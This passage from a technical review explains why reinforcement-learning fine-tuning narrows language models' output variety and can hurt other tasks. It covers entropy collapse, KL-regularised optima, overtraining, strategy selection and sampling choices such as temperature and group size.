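They suspect that the optimiser causes the discrepancy. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, in which each logit moves in proportion to its gradient, but developers normally train language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients. The derivation also treats every logit as a separate parameter, whereas in a real model an update on one prompt changes the probabilities on others. The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, because Cui and colleagues compared the overall shape of two curves across a run,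 while Jin and colleagues asked whether the covariance tracks noisy changes between steps. The covariance may explain the long decline without predicting each step.

Jin and colleagues trace the collapse to tokens with positive advantage. A positive advantage shifts probability to the sampled token from all the others. Most sampled tokens are ones that were already likely, so this concentrates the distribution. A negative advantage does the reverse and moves probability from likely tokens to the alternatives. They tested this by training on only one kind of token at a time:

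| Tokens used in training | Final entropy | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Zero or positive advantage only | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Zero or negative advantage only | 0.884 | 42.7% |

The sign of the advantage matters, but covariance also helps to identify which tokens do the most to reduce entropy, even if it predicts the size of each change poorly. In two further runs, Jin and colleagues ignored a small share of tokens. Entropy ended at 0.06 when they picked these at random from the tokens with positive advantage, and at 0.21 when they picked the same share by high covariance.

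The table is also evidence against the entropy-performance law as a general rule. The last two runs reached almost the same accuracy, although one ended with 60 times the entropy of the other. Jin and colleagues also did a run with an adjustable entropy bonus that kept entropy close to its starting value of 0.37. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 10% to 34%, compared with 31% when entropy collapsed. If accuracy rose only as entropy fell, the run with the bonus should have gained very little.

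The link between entropy and average accuracy also varies by task. Their rank correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, but 0.05 on the 2025 AIME problems and +0.63 on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. In a repeat with a Llama model, the correlation on IF-Eval was −0.83. Cui and colleagues fitted their law only to runs without entropy control. The law can still describe those runs, but b − a is a limit on that recipe, not on reward training in general.

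*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) combines the two ideas. It estimates each sampled token's effect as the advantage multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the token and the current probabilities.

### What a perfect optimiser would produce

The explanations so far concern the path that training takes. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, instead ask where training would end if it had unlimited samples and perfect optimisation. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy is

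π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( R(y) / β )

where R(y) is the reward for response y. For any two responses, this gives

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β )

When β is small, even a slight difference in reward produces an enormous ratio between the responses' probabilities. With β at 0.001, a response that scores 0.1 more than an equally likely alternative ends up about 10⁴³ times as probable. This matters most in RLHF, where a reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score.

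If two answers earn equal rewards, as two right answers do in RLVR, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. In the three-answer example with two right answers, the perfect policy at a small β would give them probabilities of about 0.875 and 0.125. Whole solutions, such as two proofs of several hundred tokens, can differ in starting probability by many orders of magnitude, so a policy that keeps their ratio may in practice produce only one of them.

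A response that starts out less likely than another can become the more likely one only if its reward is higher, and β determines how much higher it must be. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, one response has a reward of 1.0, and another has a reward of 0.75 but starts out about 6.7 times as likely. The higher-reward response becomes the more likely one only if β is below about 0.13.

The experiment used a very simple task, in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model received the same reward for writing either 1 or 2. Across all the penalty weights tested, ordinary training ended with the model writing only one of the numbers in all but one run. In most runs that number was 1, which the starting model already favoured. When correct answers that were less likely under the reference model earned a slightly higher reward, many runs kept both numbers at close to equal frequency.

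GX-Chen and colleagues show that both reverse and forward KL penalties can have an optimum with one peak or several, depending mainly on β, the rewards and the starting probabilities. Many researchers had blamed the loss of variety on the direction of the penalty, because reverse KL, the usual form, has a reputation for picking out one peak of a distribution and forward KL for covering them all. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) disagree about what to prioritise, and argue that the field has neglected other measures of divergence that could preserve variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to an earlier cause, the aim of maximising average reward. On that view, a KL penalty only resists the collapse, and works only with careful tuning.

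### Training too long on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, look at which problems the updates come from. A problem that the policy solves with probability p contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to pass@k. The benefit of raising p a little is therefore proportional to

k · (1 − p)^(k−1)

The derivative of pass@k with respect to p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 256, this is 198 for a problem with p = 0.001 and less than a trillionth for one with p = 1/8. If at least one of eight samples is correct, the best estimate of p is at least 1/8, and at that rate the policy would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on the problem would add almost nothing to coverage, but it would still concentrate probability on the solutions the policy already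 produces most often. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining, and by their measure most updates are overtraining even in the first epoch.

One success in eight attempts is only rough evidence of how often the policy solves a problem. If its chance of success on each attempt is p = 0.01, it will still succeed at least once in eight attempts 8% of the time, but at least once in 256 attempts only 92% of the time. When Chen and colleagues allow for this uncertainty, about 97% of the weight still falls on problems with no successes.

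Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a standard set of about 7,500 mathematics problems raised the share of problems it answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts from 16% to 64%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average accuracy on two harder tests barely changed (pass@1 went from 37.3% to 37.7%), but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

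During training, the model began to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts beforehand, but it stopped solving a larger number, so coverage fell overall. Chen and colleagues conclude that lower coverage after training does not prove that the model learned nothing new.

Results from Jin and colleagues fit this account. Training on 616 problems instead of 17,000 produced a narrower policy, with a final entropy between 0.02 and 0.03 rather than 0.118. Making four updates from each batch of samples, instead of one, had a similar effect.

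### Evidence that separates the explanations

The three explanations lead to different predictions. If feedback from sampling is the cause, variety should shrink even among equally good answers and even without a KL penalty. If the KL-regularised objective is the cause, equally good answers should keep their original relative probabilities, and changing the rewards should matter more than improving the search. If overtraining is the cause, the narrowing should come from training on problems the model already solves, and stopping early or skipping those problems should prevent it.

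Cui and colleagues and Chen and colleagues saw the narrowing with the KL weight set to zero. At that setting, the formula no longer gives a single best policy, because any split of probability among the right answers earns the same average reward. GX-Chen and colleagues' result explains why a weak penalty doesn't preserve variety, but something else must cause the collapse when there is no penalty.

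The experiment with 1 and 2 supports the same conclusion. A perfect optimiser would have kept the starting ratio between the two numbers. Ordinary training instead almost eliminated one of them, which the objective doesn't require unless the starting model hardly ever wrote that number. The success of the extra reward doesn't show what causes the narrowing, because rewarding rare answers more would also counteract the feedback loop.

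d'Aliberti and colleagues left the rewards unchanged and intervened in the loop. They stored one example of each right solution the model had found and kept training on all of them equally often, however rarely the policy now sampled them. Both accuracy and variety improved. This supports the feedback explanation, although the extra training on stored examples also changes what the optimiser is maximising.

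Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of overtraining. They restricted training to problems with a given number of right answers out of eight. Training only on problems with no right answers raised pass@256 above the starting model's score on harder tests, while training on problems with more right answers tended to lower it. However, the number of right answers also determines the sign of the updates. Their method gives −1 to every wrong answer without subtracting a group average, so problems with no right answers produce only negative updates, and problems with eight produce only positive ones. Jin and colleagues' explanation predicts the same order of results.

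Jin and colleagues' runs with only positive or only negative updates help separate the effect of an update's direction from the effect of overtraining. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, so every update in these runs came from a problem with at least one right answer, which Chen and colleagues would class as overtraining. Pass@64 on the mathematics tests averaged 68.4% before training, 73.5% after training with only negative updates, and 67.7% with only positive ones. The direction of the updates therefore affects coverage even when the model is practising problems it can already solve.

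Early stopping tests the effect of the amount of training more cleanly, because it doesn't change the type of update. Chen and colleagues compared 5 epochs with 20, using a method that already gives less weight to right answers. On the MinervaMath test, pass@256 was 80.9% for the starting model, 79.4% after 5 epochs and 77.9% after 20. Longer training reduced coverage, but half of the three-point drop came in the first 5 epochs, and the later epochs still raised pass@1 on this test from 36.0% to 38.9%.

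## How the best policy on the training tasks can fail on other tasks

Narrowing a model's behaviour does no harm if the behaviour that remains works on every task. But training favours whatever scores best on the training tasks, regardless of how it does on other tasks. A model that starts with several behaviours can therefore end up with one that fails on other tasks, even if it started with one that would have worked.

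### Identical questions with two labels

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced this failure on purpose in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They labelled each of a set of multiple-choice science questions "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", placing the label before the question, and wrote answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. Every answer begins with the character's name, so a program can count how often the model behaves as each character.

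The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on 375 questions, each of which appeared under both labels and with both characters' answers. Afterwards the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whatever the label. The researchers then ran GRPO on 480 questions that all had label A, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name the model used.

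Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. The model now answered as Alice nearly every time, so it refused the questions under label B. Training on label B instead gave the same result with the labels reversed. The model hadn't forgotten any science, since it could still answer the same questions under label A, with accuracy close to the 0.65 it had scored before the experiment began.

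The result held when the researchers changed one part of the set-up at a time.

| Version of the experiment | Accuracy on the trained kind of question | Accuracy on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters) | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Larger model (Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters) | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Characters give a wrong letter instead of refusing | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
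| No labels; reading questions in training, science questions as the other kind | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| No names; one character reasons in English, the other in Chinese | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

In the last version, the researchers trained the model on questions with the label for the character that reasons in Chinese. The model then reasoned in Chinese on 95% of questions with the other label, up from 40%, although the reward never depended on the language.

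The set-up is artificial because Barzdukas and colleagues taught the model only behaviours that succeed under one label and fail under the other. If the examples had included a character who answers correctly under both labels, that character would have received the same reward as Alice in training on label A, so the reward could not have separated them. The experiment proves that training can destroy performance on a task the model is able to do, but it does not show how often success on one task is tied to failure on another in ordinary models. The researchers also found it hard to remove several of the simplifications at once.

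### Concentration and amplification

What happens in a tie depends on the starting probabilities. Barzdukas and colleagues analyse a model that mixes fixed behaviours, where training can change only how often each one appears. Let w_i be the probability of behaviour i, r_i its average reward on the training tasks, and R̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. Each probability comes from a logit η_i, and the policy gradient changes it at the rate

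dη_i/dt = w_i · (r_i − R̄)

They prove two results for the case where the rewards are not all equal. The first, concentration, is that the probability of every behaviour with less than the highest reward eventually falls to zero. The second, amplification, is that among behaviours that tie for the highest reward, the ratio of a more likely one's probability to a less likely one's keeps growing, for the same reason as it does between two equally correct answers.

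For example, suppose A, B and C start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and A and B earn a reward of 1 while C earns 0. By the time C has fallen to about 1%, A has risen to 78% and B has fallen to 21%. A has gone from being 1.7 times as likely as B to 3.7 times as likely.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether B eventually disappears too, but their equations imply that it does. The changes in the logits sum to zero, so as C's logit falls without limit, at least one of the others must rise without limit. The difference between exp(−η_B) and exp(−η_A) stays constant, which keeps B's logit bounded, so only A's can rise without limit.

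The amplification comes from the optimisation method rather than from the reward. Natural gradient ascent, which scales each step according to how much it changes the probabilities, would keep A and B in their original ratio while eliminating C. A KL penalty can have a similar effect, and the next model relies on one.

### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, apply the idea of selection to ordinary reasoning. In their model, a policy first chooses a strategy z for the prompt x and then uses it to produce an answer y:

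π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

All tasks share one fixed library of strategies, and each task has a subset that is valid for it. The model represents every prompt as a fixed list of numbers, called its features. The overlap c between the features of a new prompt x′ and those of a training prompt x_i measures how much of a change in the logits on x_i carries over to x′. The full change carries over at c = 1, none does at c = 0, and the logits on x′ change in the opposite direction when c is negative.

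Their transfer theorem says what training does to the choice of strategy on a prompt it never used:

π_t(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) · ∏ᵢ [ π_t(z | x_i) / π₀(z | x_i) ]^c(x′, x_i)

Here π₀ is the starting policy and π_t is the policy at time t. To get a strategy's probability on the new task at time t, we start with its original probability on that task. For each training prompt, we multiply by the factor by which training changed the strategy's probability on that prompt, raised to the power of the overlap. We then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

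Suppose there is a single training prompt, and a model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on both that prompt and a new one. Training changes these to 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04 on the training prompt, so C falls to a fifth of its original probability. If the overlap is 0.5, C falls from 0.20 to 0.09 on the new prompt. The model is then less than half as likely to use C there as it was before, even though training never tested C on that prompt.

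The theorem becomes simpler if training continues until it converges and the KL penalty is very small but not zero. Give each strategy a support score by adding up the overlaps of all the training prompts on which it is valid. Only the strategies with the highest score, the set S, survive on the new task, and they keep their original proportions. If M is the set of strategies that the new task accepts, then

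probability of a valid strategy = π₀(S ∩ M | x′) / π₀(S | x′)

If training favours A and B equally, C disappears, A rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B rises to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Cheng and colleagues note that without a KL penalty, the policy collapses to the valid strategy that was most likely at the start, which here is A (last column of the table).

| Strategies the new task accepts | Before training | After training, tiny KL penalty | After training, no KL penalty |
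|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1 |
| B or C | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0 |
| C only | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The training is the same for all three tasks, and whether accuracy on a task rises or falls depends only on which strategies the task needs. These figures assume that the model always carries out a valid strategy correctly. If it succeeds with A only 80% of the time, its accuracy on the first task rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The theorem for final accuracy also assumes that training doesn't change how well the model carries out each strategy on the new task.

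The limit is stricter than the example suggests, because only the strategies with the highest support survive. Suppose all 100 training prompts overlap equally with the new task. A strategy that works on 99 of them disappears if another works on all 100. In a real run, which stops early, the weaker strategy would decline much more slowly.

### What mathematics training did to other tasks

Cheng and colleagues used GRPO to train two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They tested both on mathematics and on 14 other benchmarks. On 8 of those 14, one model improved and the other got worse, although in two of those eight at least one of the changes was smaller than a percentage point.

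| Test (score before → after) | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling a software tool) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

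The theorem allows for this, because two models can have different starting preferences and represent the same prompts differently. But it could fit almost any pattern of gains and losses, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure the overlaps or the surviving strategies in either model. Unlike Gemma, Qwen had not already been through instruction training, so some of its gains, such as the jump on CoQA, may instead come from learning to answer in the expected form.

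One of the ToolUse questions asks for five facts about axolotls. The original Qwen model makes a single correct tool call. After mathematics training, it makes the same call but then continues with an imagined exchange and repeats the call, so the grader marks it wrong. As with Alice and Bob, the model can still do what the task requires, but it fails because of extra behaviour it picked up in training.

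Scores on tasks close to the training tasks were also easier to predict. Cheng and colleagues fitted simple curves to the results from the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350. The curves predicted the later mathematics scores well but predicted the coding and planning scores less reliably.

### Strategies before and after training

To see whether training had changed the choice of strategy, Cheng and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with the version trained on mathematics. They sampled 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, described the strategy in each response and grouped responses with matching strategies, without labels showing which model had written them. A second model checked the results. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24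 in the original model to 2.66 in the trained one, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78).

One programming task is to find the smallest difference between two numbers whose positions in a list are at least a given distance apart. Of the original model's 16 responses, eight used binary search on a sorted list, six compared pairs directly and two used a third method. All 16 responses from the trained model used binary search.

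The trained model used a strategy absent from all 16 of the original model's responses to the same question in 12.7% of its responses. On another programming question, all 16 original responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search. This doesn't establish that training created those strategies. A strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time, and a second batch of original responses would also have contained strategies missing from the first.

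Selection can also explain why training sometimes raises coverage and sometimes lowers it. Training most affects whether a model solves a question within 1,024 attempts when the model's chance of success on each attempt is around 1 in 1,024. If only one strategy works and the model rarely uses it, reward training can push its frequency below that level or well above it without the model gaining or losing a strategy outright.

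| Test | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| BoxNet | Qwen | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |
| BoxNet | Gemma | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Coverage fell in five of the six combinations of model and mathematics test, in line with an earlier finding by Yue and colleagues. Coverage rose for both models on BoxNet, a planning task about moving boxes to their targets, where the original models rarely succeeded. Gemma's successes became less frequent overall but were spread over more questions.

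The AIME figures are weak evidence because each test has only 30 questions. Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 comes from two questions. The original model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. The rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two questions, and neither change is statistically significant.

Some changes on individual questions are much less likely to be due to chance. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training, the model stopped solving a programming question that it had previously solved in 375 of 1,024 attempts. One of the original solutions sorted the numbers first, which makes the calculation fast, but every program from the trained model ran out of time. On a different question, the same training raised the number of successes from 0 to 74. Gemma, trained only on mathematics, went from 0 to 749 successes on one BoxNet question.

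### Why imitation forgets more

Cheng and colleagues also trained both models by supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and Qwen got worse on 10 of them.

Their explanation is that a reward supports every strategy that works, while imitation supports only the one in the example. They prove that if imitation runs to convergence, only the strategies with the most support from the demonstrations survive on a new task. Suppose strategies A and B both solve the training problems, but the teacher always uses A. Reward training with a tiny KL penalty keeps B at 0.375 in the earlier example, while imitation removes it. Imitation leaves only A even if the teacher uses A on 60 prompts and B on 40, all equally relevant to the new task.

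This would also explain why Gemma lost more than Qwen. The teacher was a Qwen model, so its strategies were probably closer to those the smaller Qwen model already tended to use, and imitating them would have changed that model less.

The comparison overstates how much of the difference is due to imitation itself. The two methods used very different learning rates, and Qwen learned far more mathematics from the demonstrations, reaching 63% on AIME 2024 compared with 33% after reward training. On the two chemistry and fact-checking tests where both fine-tuned models scored zero, the models may have failed to answer in the required format rather than lost all relevant knowledge.

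In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the methods more fairly by training dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model with each and matching versions that did equally well on the new task. Reward training still preserved earlier abilities much better. Across both methods, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models.

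The image experiment also tested whether imitation necessarily causes more forgetting than reward training. The task was to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. The researchers calculated which correct labels would change the original network's outputs least and trained the network to imitate those. This caused less forgetting than reward training did. In the two-stage model, such labels include every valid answer in the proportions that the starting policy already favoured. Imitation causes more forgetting when its examples don't match those proportions, as examples from another model usually don't.

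*Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared how much reward training and imitation forget in simulations with simple bell curves. Reward training forgot more when the starting policy had a single peak, as one might expect, since it corresponds to reverse KL, which has a reputation for picking out one peak. It forgot less when the starting policy had several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model.

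### Is the library of strategies fixed?

The two-stage model assumes that training chooses among strategies the model already has. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, give evidence for treating the choice of a strategy separately from how well the model carries it out. They had models from before and after reward training finish partial solutions that were already committed to one reasoning pattern. The trained models used successful patterns more often, but their success rate within a pattern was often almost unchanged, especially in a puzzle about reaching a target number by adding and subtracting.

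The assumption fails in an experiment from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026). They trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "dff" with "b", and always showed it one rule at a time. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

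At first the model became better at applying single rules. Later it began to combine them, for example rewriting "bae" directly as "a" instead of first turning "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a". Such combined steps overtook single ones after about 12,500 iterations, and the model reused them on new problems. On the two hardest levels, the starting model had solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each, but the trained model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. The paper reports a similar result for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits.

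Whether these steps are new depends partly on how "new" is defined. The starting model gave every string some probability, however tiny, so formally training only changed the probabilities. But a strategy that doesn't appear in thousands of samples is unavailable in practice, and a theory that counts it among the starting model's strategies doesn't explain how the model came to use it.

Other results are mixed. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models made almost no progress on programming puzzles for a long time and then improved abruptly. The paper interprets this as the discovery of new procedures. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and tested them on problems that required combining those skills. Accuracy on the separate skills was often above 69%, but in most settings it stayed near zero on unfamiliar problems.

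A fixed library of strategies may therefore be a fair approximation for a short run, like the 200 steps that Cheng and colleagues used, but a poor one for long training that rewards combining strategies. The risk of selection remains even if training can add new strategies to the library. Once a new shortcut earns more reward than the older strategies, training will favour it, including on tasks where only the older ones work.

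### Do training problems affect one another?

The theorem also assumes that the features of different training prompts are orthogonal, so their overlap is zero and an update on one prompt doesn't affect the others. Cheng and colleagues chose this assumption for clarity and say the analysis extends to features that are only linearly independent. Both versions require at least as many feature dimensions as training prompts and assume that the features stay fixed throughout training.

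Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, measured how training problems affect one another. For a small learning rate η, an update on response y to problem x changes the log-probability of another response y′ to problem x′ by about

η · K · A(x, y)

where A is the advantage and K is the dot product of the two responses' gradients. A positive K means that reinforcing one response also makes the other more likely, and a negative K means that it makes the other less likely. If problems didn't affect one another, K would be zero between them.

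Nguyen and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracked solutions that the starting models had written. As training went on, each update affected other problems more, and the updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions. Pass@1 kept rising, but after about 300 steps pass@256 fell below the starting model's level. They also found that coverage fell most between checkpoints where this interference was strongest.

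Lower probability for an old solution isn't always a loss, since the model may now solve the same problem in another way. But the drop in probability is linked to falling coverage, which suggests that some of it was a loss. Nguyen and colleagues argue that problems the model already solves provide most of the learning signal, and that the strategies rewarded on those problems then spread to problems that need different ones.

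This makes the failure that the theorem describes more likely in practice. The overlaps can change during training, and if they grow, a preference learned on one set of problems increasingly affects others as training continues.

### What this means for exploration

Exploration can help a policy keep several strategies that all work in training. The extra strategies are useful only if a new task needs one that training would otherwise have removed.

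Keeping B can also lower accuracy on new tasks. Suppose one policy uses A with probability 0.625 and B with probability 0.375, and another always uses A. Some new tasks accept only A, the rest accept only B, and the model can't tell them apart. With a single attempt at each task, the mixed policy has higher average accuracy if more than half of the new tasks need B, and lower average accuracy if fewer than half do.

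With eight attempts and a way to recognise a right answer, the mixed policy solves 99.96% of the tasks that need A and 97.7% of those that need B. It then does better than the narrow policy if more than about 1 task in 2,500 needs B. Keeping B also stops lowering performance on tasks that need A if the model can tell from the prompt which strategy to use. A model that keeps B but chooses between A and B at random still needs to learn this.

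No amount of sampling on the training tasks would preserve strategy C, because C earns less on those tasks and trying it more often only gives stronger evidence for dropping it. Preserving C requires either a stronger KL penalty, which also slows the learning of better strategies, or training tasks on which C succeeds. Adding such tasks increases the variety of tasks rather than of actions, and it has drawbacks too. The extra coding problems raised Qwen's coverage on BoxNet from 51% to 67%, but its ToolUse score fell further, from 22.7% to 20.6%.

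The same is true of Bob. He always refuses under label A, so more exploration would only have helped the model stop answering as Bob sooner. Training on questions with label B as well would have rewarded the model for keeping both characters and choosing between them based on the label.

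## Widening the sampling: temperature, more samples and entropy control

The simplest ways to make a policy explore more during training don't change the reward, unlike a novelty bonus, which rewards the model for being different. A trainer can sample tokens more randomly, sample more responses to each prompt, or change the update so that the policy's output distribution narrows more slowly. These methods solve different problems, since a policy can stay very random and still never sample the one solution that works.

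### Temperature

Sampling at temperature τ divides each token's logit z by τ before converting the logits into probabilities:

π_τ(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ exp(z_u / τ)

This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at τ = 1, they have probabilities of 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03 at τ = 0.6, and 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at τ = 2. The formula applies in the same way to a choice between two synonyms and a choice between two methods of proof, and Yang and colleagues note that temperature does not systematically encourage deeper or more structural exploration.

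High temperatures do most damage to long responses, because a real vocabulary has many tokens that make no sense at a given point, and a longer response has more chances to sample one. Suppose that at every position one sensible token has a probability of 0.9999, and 100,000 useless tokens share the remaining 0.0001 equally. At τ = 1, 90% of 1,000-token responses contain no useless tokens. At τ = 1.2, the useless tokens have a combined probability of 0.3% at each position, and only 4% of responses contain none. At τ = 2, their combined probability is 76% at each position.

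Roush (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, compared sampling rules in coding agents built from three Qwen3.5 models. At τ = 2, the agents resolved none of 100 software issues with top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, or with top-k, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. They resolved 46 to 62 with top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest. Dividing every logit by τ doesn't change which tokens qualify. Roush tested finished models. In training, excluding unlikely tokens would also mean that the responses no longer come from exactly the policy that the optimiser updates. *Let it Calm* (2025) avoids some of the damage from high temperature by starting each response at a high temperature and lowering it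 later, since variety is most useful early, while the model is still uncertain how to proceed.

Within a moderate range, a higher temperature helps training. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. The run at 1.0 started with lower test accuracy but improved more in the end. At 0.6, entropy either started very low or fell to near zero within about 100 steps, after which learning slowed and then stalled. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in training an 8-billion-parameter model to write code. Lower temperatures kept entropy steadier but gave worse results, while high ones risked letting entropy grow out of control.

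Temperature doesn't stop entropy collapse, however. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary GRPO at different temperatures. The path of entropy changed slightly, but entropy kept falling at both high and low temperatures.

A classification by Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, helps to explain why. The effect of an update on entropy depends both on how likely the sampled token was and on whether the answer was right:

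| Sampled token | In a right answer | In a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

A higher temperature puts more unlikely tokens into both right and wrong answers. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by adding 64 extra responses to each batch of 4,096. Extra right answers sampled at high temperature raised entropy, while extra wrong answers sampled the same way made it fall faster than under plain GRPO. Ordinary training uses both kinds of answer, so the effects at least partly cancel.

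Extra randomness also does little to help with problems the model can't yet solve. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) sampled 16 responses to each of about 2,000 mathematics prompts at several temperatures. Temperature had much less effect on the share of prompts where all 16 answers were wrong than on the share where all 16 were right. Raising it therefore mostly produced new mistakes on problems the model could already solve.

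### More samples per prompt

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G responses contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G

| Chance of success per response | G = 16 | G = 64 | G = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 40% |

GRPO gets no signal from a group of responses that are all wrong or all right, since every advantage is zero. Such groups are common. When He and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of their mathematics problems from a 7-billion-parameter model, the model got none right on 21% of the problems and all right on 32%, which left only 46% with any signal. A 32-billion-parameter model also got none right on 21%, but got all right on 42%.

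He and colleagues removed these groups from their batches. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus still acts on a group with no reward signal and can make training less stable.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) across checkpoints between a model's performance and the share of problems in a batch where every sample failed. This is weak evidence that these problems hold a model back, since a weaker model also fails more problems.

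Even when sampling finds rare successes, they contribute little to a GRPO update. GRPO gives each right answer a larger advantage when right answers are rare, but there are fewer of them to reinforce. The right answers' advantages, summed and divided by the group size, come to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses in the group that are right. This is 0.5 when half the responses are right, but only about 0.1 when 1% are.

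#### How many samples are worth paying for

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps with 16 responses per prompt. Further training with 16 responses lowered its mathematics scores, while training with 512 raised them. The larger groups also used the hardware more efficiently, nearly doubling the number of responses generated per hour.

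Their theory gives a reason to draw more samples beyond the higher chance of finding a success. They consider a single update to the probabilities of possible next tokens, some right and some wrong. Among the sampled tokens, the update promotes the right ones and demotes the wrong ones, which always helps. But when the sampled tokens earn a positive reward overall, the update also lowers the logits of every unsampled token, including right ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 goes unsampled 85% of the time in a group of 16 and 0.6% of the time in a group of 512. In a simulation with 10,000 right tokens out of 128,000, small groups left some right tokens less likely than before training, while very large groups made every right token more likely.

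A fixed budget forces a choice between larger groups and more updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure the budget as

C = problems per batch × responses per problem × number of updates

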